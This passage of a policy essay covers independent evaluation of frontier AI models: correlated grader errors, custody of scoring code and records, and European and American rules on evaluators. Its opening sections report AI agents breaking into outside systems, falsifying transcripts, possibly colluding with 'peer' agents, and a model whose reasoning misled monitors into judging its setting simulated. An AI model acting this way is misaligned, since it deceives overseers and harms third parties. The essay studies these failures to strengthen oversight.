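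Adding a second grader helps less if it makes the same mistakes. Suppose two graders each miss a share *m* of the faults, and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 - *m*).

If two models each miss 10% of cases, together they miss 1% when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail on the same cases. Two models from one developer probably share a good deal of training, so their errors may well be correlated.

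A grader might also cooperate with the model it is grading. METR thinks the agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", and an analysis agent with the same inclination might play down what they did. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have caught a lie.

Anthropic relied on its own models in a similar way. It first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the break-ins at its outside evaluator, and they found three. Anthropic discovered a fourth only because it noticed, while assembling transcripts for METR, a set that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but it would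 be more so if another developer's model had reviewed a sample.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead the AI monitors that check it. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitors on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its surroundings were simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results of its actions, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Even a copy of the same model may therefore judge better when it can't see the original's reasoning. An evaluator could use one monitor that sees only actions and another that also sees the reasoning, since some cheating is visible only in the reasoning.

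### Who should hold the scorer, the records and the grader

The simplest change is for someone other than the developer to hold the scoring code, on machines that neither the developer nor the agents can reach. An agent that broke into the developer's systems would not find the code there, but it might attack whoever held it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might have clues, so a small evaluator that held the scoring code would need very good security.

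A separate system should also record each run, so that the agent can add to the record only by acting and can never change earlier entries. In October, METR argued that developers and evaluators should treat the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. Even a record that the agent can't change can have gaps. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry were missing a little activity, partly because of technical resets. The owner of the hardware could also alter the record unless a copy went straight to someone else.

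Grading with a model from a different developer should reduce shared errors and make cooperation less likely, but it would not remove either problem. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models from Anthropic and OpenAI whether the target of the attack was a real person, all of them sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking it was not. A developer may also object to sending confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers. The evaluator could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model may be a weaker grader.

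People should also check some of the graders' work. A random sample of 30 transcripts from the Hugging Face inquiry would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one that an agent had falsified. But the transcripts are very long, so a person would have to read them in extracts and could easily miss the false entry. Random samples also tend to miss rare faults, so evaluators should check both random extracts and everything the AI graders flag. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators compare their interpretation of an agent's work with the transcript.

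Anthropic found that its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. An evaluator could require a second person to approve each dismissal, ideally someone who would not have to repeat the test if the warning were correct.

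## What laws require and what government evaluators add

Most of the safeguards described so far need the developer's consent. A law can make some of them compulsory, and a government can also test models itself. The table compares the main European and American rules on outside evaluation.

| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Test of independence | Who checks the evaluator |
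|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer | Left open | "Adequate" access, information and time | No dependence on the developer | The developer judges its qualifications |
| European Commission's own evaluations | Commission | Presumably the Commission | Up to employee level, including the weights | Ties to any AI provider | Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | Neither has a financial interest in the other | Nobody |
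| New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 | Developer, if it uses one | Left open | None guaranteed | No compulsory audit | Nobody |
| White House accord | Developer | Left open | None announced | The word "independent" | A committee of the developer's board reads the reports |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and limit serious risks. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose drafters expected these obligations to cover about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's section on these risks, requires companies that sign to have independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests.

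An evaluator is independent under the code if it has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and is free from the company's control when it reaches conclusions. The code does not specify how much money creates dependence. A large consultancy that earned 1% of its revenue from a developer would probably qualify, while a small evaluator that earned half its revenue that way probably would not. The definition covers only ties to the company under test and its affiliates, so Anthropic could count as an independent evaluator of OpenAI. It protects the evaluator's conclusions but not what it publishes.

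The terms on access are better. Evaluators should get enough computing power, engineering support and time. The suggested minimum for most tests is 20 business days, far more than some evaluators have had. Where appropriate, evaluators should also see the model's chain of thought and test the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not store or analyse the test's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. Many developers have been unwilling to promise this.

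Under the code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. But a developer could offer unattractive terms, receive no suitable applications and go ahead alone, as long as it took the extra uncertainty into account. The European think tank interface had argued for a similar exemption because there are so few evaluators. It also wanted the EU to accredit evaluators, which would have made it harder for a developer to reject a good one as unqualified, but the code has no accreditation scheme.

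### Evaluations by the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate a model itself, and has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. *Article 92* of the AI Act provides for fines if a developer refuses access, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August. The Commission may demand the model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it, and every level of access that employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the Commission's work. No evaluator in the voluntary arrangements described earlier has comparable rights.

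However, the Commission must specify in each decision what kind of access it wants and by when. It therefore has to know what to ask for, and a developer that resents the investigation has little reason to mention a useful database the Commission overlooked.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, through an open call, from a standing list or from its scientific panel. These experts must be independent of all AI providers, so a rival's testing team would not qualify. The Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before, since an evaluator can become dependent on a government client too. A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission decides. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each member of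 Transluce's team.

None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argued on behalf of the non-profit Future of Life Institute that the draft's rules were weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the past five years. The Commission then added a declaration of interest to the final text.

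Uuk accepted that strict rules on past jobs could leave too few evaluators, and proposed waiving them until August 2028 so that people could move over from industry. But he wanted a rule to take effect immediately that would make experts wait 12 months before joining a provider. He was right to restrict future jobs first, since they are the stronger temptation. The final rules on experts don't include this waiting period. They also don't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, although Uuk had asked for published summaries.

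### Illinois, New York and California

Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, any frontier-model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an audit every year. The Senate-passed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, calls for an "independent audit" but does not define "independent". It forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. The signed law has the same conditions, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client guide, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

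This test would probably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic while Anthropic owns shares in it. It would still allow an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year, which is the more common problem. An evaluator whose staff have friends, spouses or future jobs at the developer could also pass, although the report must disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest.

The audit is also narrower than an evaluation of a model. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly means publishing a safety framework, following it and reporting incidents. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer complied even if the framework sets a dangerously high threshold for taking precautions.

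Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, but the developer can restrict note-taking and make them read the materials on its premises. The developer then publishes a redacted report and sends the state the same version. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The bill exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one. A bank examiner's agency would not have to depend on that possibility to see a full report.

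The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, and later ones at most $3 million. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 have no audit requirement, so neither needs to define who counts as an independent auditor. They do require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A detailed published policy may still be useful because outsiders can hold the company to it, though the company writes the policy itself.

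### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each company promised to set up internal controls and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's own board will review the auditor's reports.

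Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump also told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". The published commitments are closer to each company policing itself with a hired auditor. Neither article defines "independent".

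In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The White House published the hiring deadline on 3 December, which left four weeks. That is enough time to sign a contract with an evaluator the company already knows, but hardly enough for an open competition.

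The accord's one advantage over the Illinois law is that its auditors should start about a year earlier. The signatories also acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might later make sense. If that happens, the contracts they sign this month could become the model for everyone else's, including any terms that let the developer edit the report.

### Licensing evaluators

None of these American rules requires anyone to check the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues discuss a proposal to license evaluators as "independent verification organizations". A public or non-profit body would decide who qualifies and for which kind of work, review a sample of their evaluations, and withdraw the licences of evaluators that did poor work.

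Some states have begun to do this. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate such organisations, but developers do not have to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for an evaluator that will pass them. Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would go further by having licensed organisations audit the largest developers every six months.

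Kalkar and colleagues argue that licensing evaluators is not enough if developers can choose among them, because developers will pick the most lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings before 2008. Suppose five licensed evaluators would find 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 90% of problems, and an unlicensed one would find only 20%. Licensing would rule out the 20% evaluator, but a developer could still choose the one that finds 60%.

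| Who picks the evaluator | Flawed systems that pass | A clean report multiplies the odds of soundness by |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, with no licensing | 80 of 100 | 1.25 |
| Developer, among licensed evaluators | 40 of 100 | 2.5 |
| Someone else, at random among licensed evaluators | 25 of 100 | 4 |

Licensing helps by removing the worst evaluator. Assigning evaluators adds an improvement that a minimum standard can provide only if it is as strict as the average evaluator.

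For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues want a separate fund administrator to assign the evaluators and pay them with compulsory fees from the companies. This resembles the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, except that companies could not leave. A developer could challenge an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. An arbitrator would make binding decisions in disputes over access. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding documents. Evaluators could not sell advice on fixing the problems to the companies they evaluate.

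The plan is thorough, but most of the bodies it requires do not exist yet. It comes from people who work for evaluation organisations, which could gain from a compulsory market. A licensing body would also have a lot of power over critics. One of the federal proposals would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models under agreements with developers. Kalkar and colleagues say that the licensing body should not conduct evaluations itself, so CAISI would be a poor choice unless it gave up its own tests.

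### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic has been circulating a different proposal in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues report that the threshold is a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

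There is a reasonable case against licensing evaluators. Licences take time to set up and favour established organisations, and a hostile government could refuse one to an evaluator whose findings it disliked. There are only a handful of competent evaluators, so excluding even one would be a significant loss.

But the lack of a licence would matter less if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator, or if the government had strong power to act on its own evidence. If the developer chooses an unlicensed evaluator and the government must meet a high bar to act, the developer would keep most of the control it has now. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

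### Government institutes and voluntary access

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for money or contract renewals. In the UK and the US, however, it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI had just reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These results are impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone to take part. The companies probably cooperate partly because they want to stay on good terms with the government.

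Such agreements proved weak in September, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code noted, in a statement published with the code, that AISI has no regulation to enforce. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its report on Mythos 5's behaviour, but AISI could not have required the submission whatever the reason for the refusal.

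The public may also learn little about government testing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, agreed in August between the White House and AI companies, for reviewing frontier models. Its rules are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewed model faced a demanding test.

Government evaluators also come from the same small profession as everyone else in the field. The code's chairs praised AISI for head-hunting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with high pay by government standards and recruiting trips to California. People move in the other direction too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, that institute's former head of AI safety, is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Bank examiners face waiting periods before moves of this kind,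 though neither move is evidence that a finding was softened.

The EU's AI Office, which carries out the Commission's evaluations, can demand access but may not have enough experts to use it well. The chairs recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people and complained that normal EU hiring rules were too slow for this job market.

### Political pressure

Ministers can influence an institute even if developers can't, most simply by changing what it studies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services. The technology secretary was therefore responsible both for attracting AI companies and for the institute that tests their models.

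The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have since been renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan.

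Under that plan, CAISI also had to study Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable and much less secure than American ones. Lutnick presented the result as proof of American dominance. The tests may have been sound, and others could repeat many of them because DeepSeek's weights are public. But a government can mislead people about relative safety by choosing to publicise a foreign competitor's faults, even if it reports every score accurately.

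European governments favour some AI developers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and argued for self-regulation. France and Germany hoped that their young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American developers. The rules passed anyway, but the episode suggests that governments might resist if the Commission had to fine a European developer.

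None of these cases shows a minister changing an evaluator's finding. The closest example comes from the US National Weather Service, which, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. In September 2019 Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and forecasters in Birmingham publicly corrected him. Five days later the service's parent agency issued an unsigned statement criticising the forecasters. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that the department had pushed for the statement after a request from the White House. The pressure worked even though a forecast is much easier to check than a judgement about AI risk.

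### Findings that companies did not want

Government institutes have published unwelcome results. In May 2024 AISI reported that all five language models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get past their safeguards. It identified the models only by colours, so readers could not tell which companies had made them.

AISI's report on the July 2026 incident was much more direct. It named Mythos 5 and embarrassed both the institute and a company that had a partnership with the British government. This is good evidence that AISI can publish bad news, although the unsanctioned actions had affected outsiders and would have been hard to keep secret.

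### Powers by law and powers by agreement

An agreement can produce better cooperation than a legal demand, because a developer's engineers may volunteer information to an institute they trust, while a company facing a fine will send the request to its lawyers. Agreements are also quicker to change when a new kind of test becomes possible.

Their main weakness is that a developer can decline testing when it expects a bad result. Suppose two of the ten models due for testing have serious faults, and their developers suspect this and withhold them. The institute could test the other eight flawlessly and find no serious faults, but its clean record would be misleading. Publishing a list of the models it requested and was refused would partly solve this, though an institute that wants to preserve good relations with developers may hesitate to do so.

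A legal power to demand access works best when held in reserve. If a developer knows that the Commission can demand the weights, it has an incentive to offer reasonable access without being forced. Britain and the US could keep their agreements and add a right to demand access when a developer refuses. That right would not protect an institute from its own government, because a minister who wanted to help a national company could tell the institute not to use it.

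That requires separation inside the government. An institute's director could have a fixed term and the right to publish without a minister's approval. British official statistics offer a precedent. In 2017 the national statistician ended ministers' early access to figures from the Office for National Statistics, so ministers now normally see them when everyone else does. Evaluations of unreleased models are harder to publish this way, because they can contain company secrets and dangerous details. But the institute could choose the redactions itself and send the full report to a parliamentary committee as well as to the minister.
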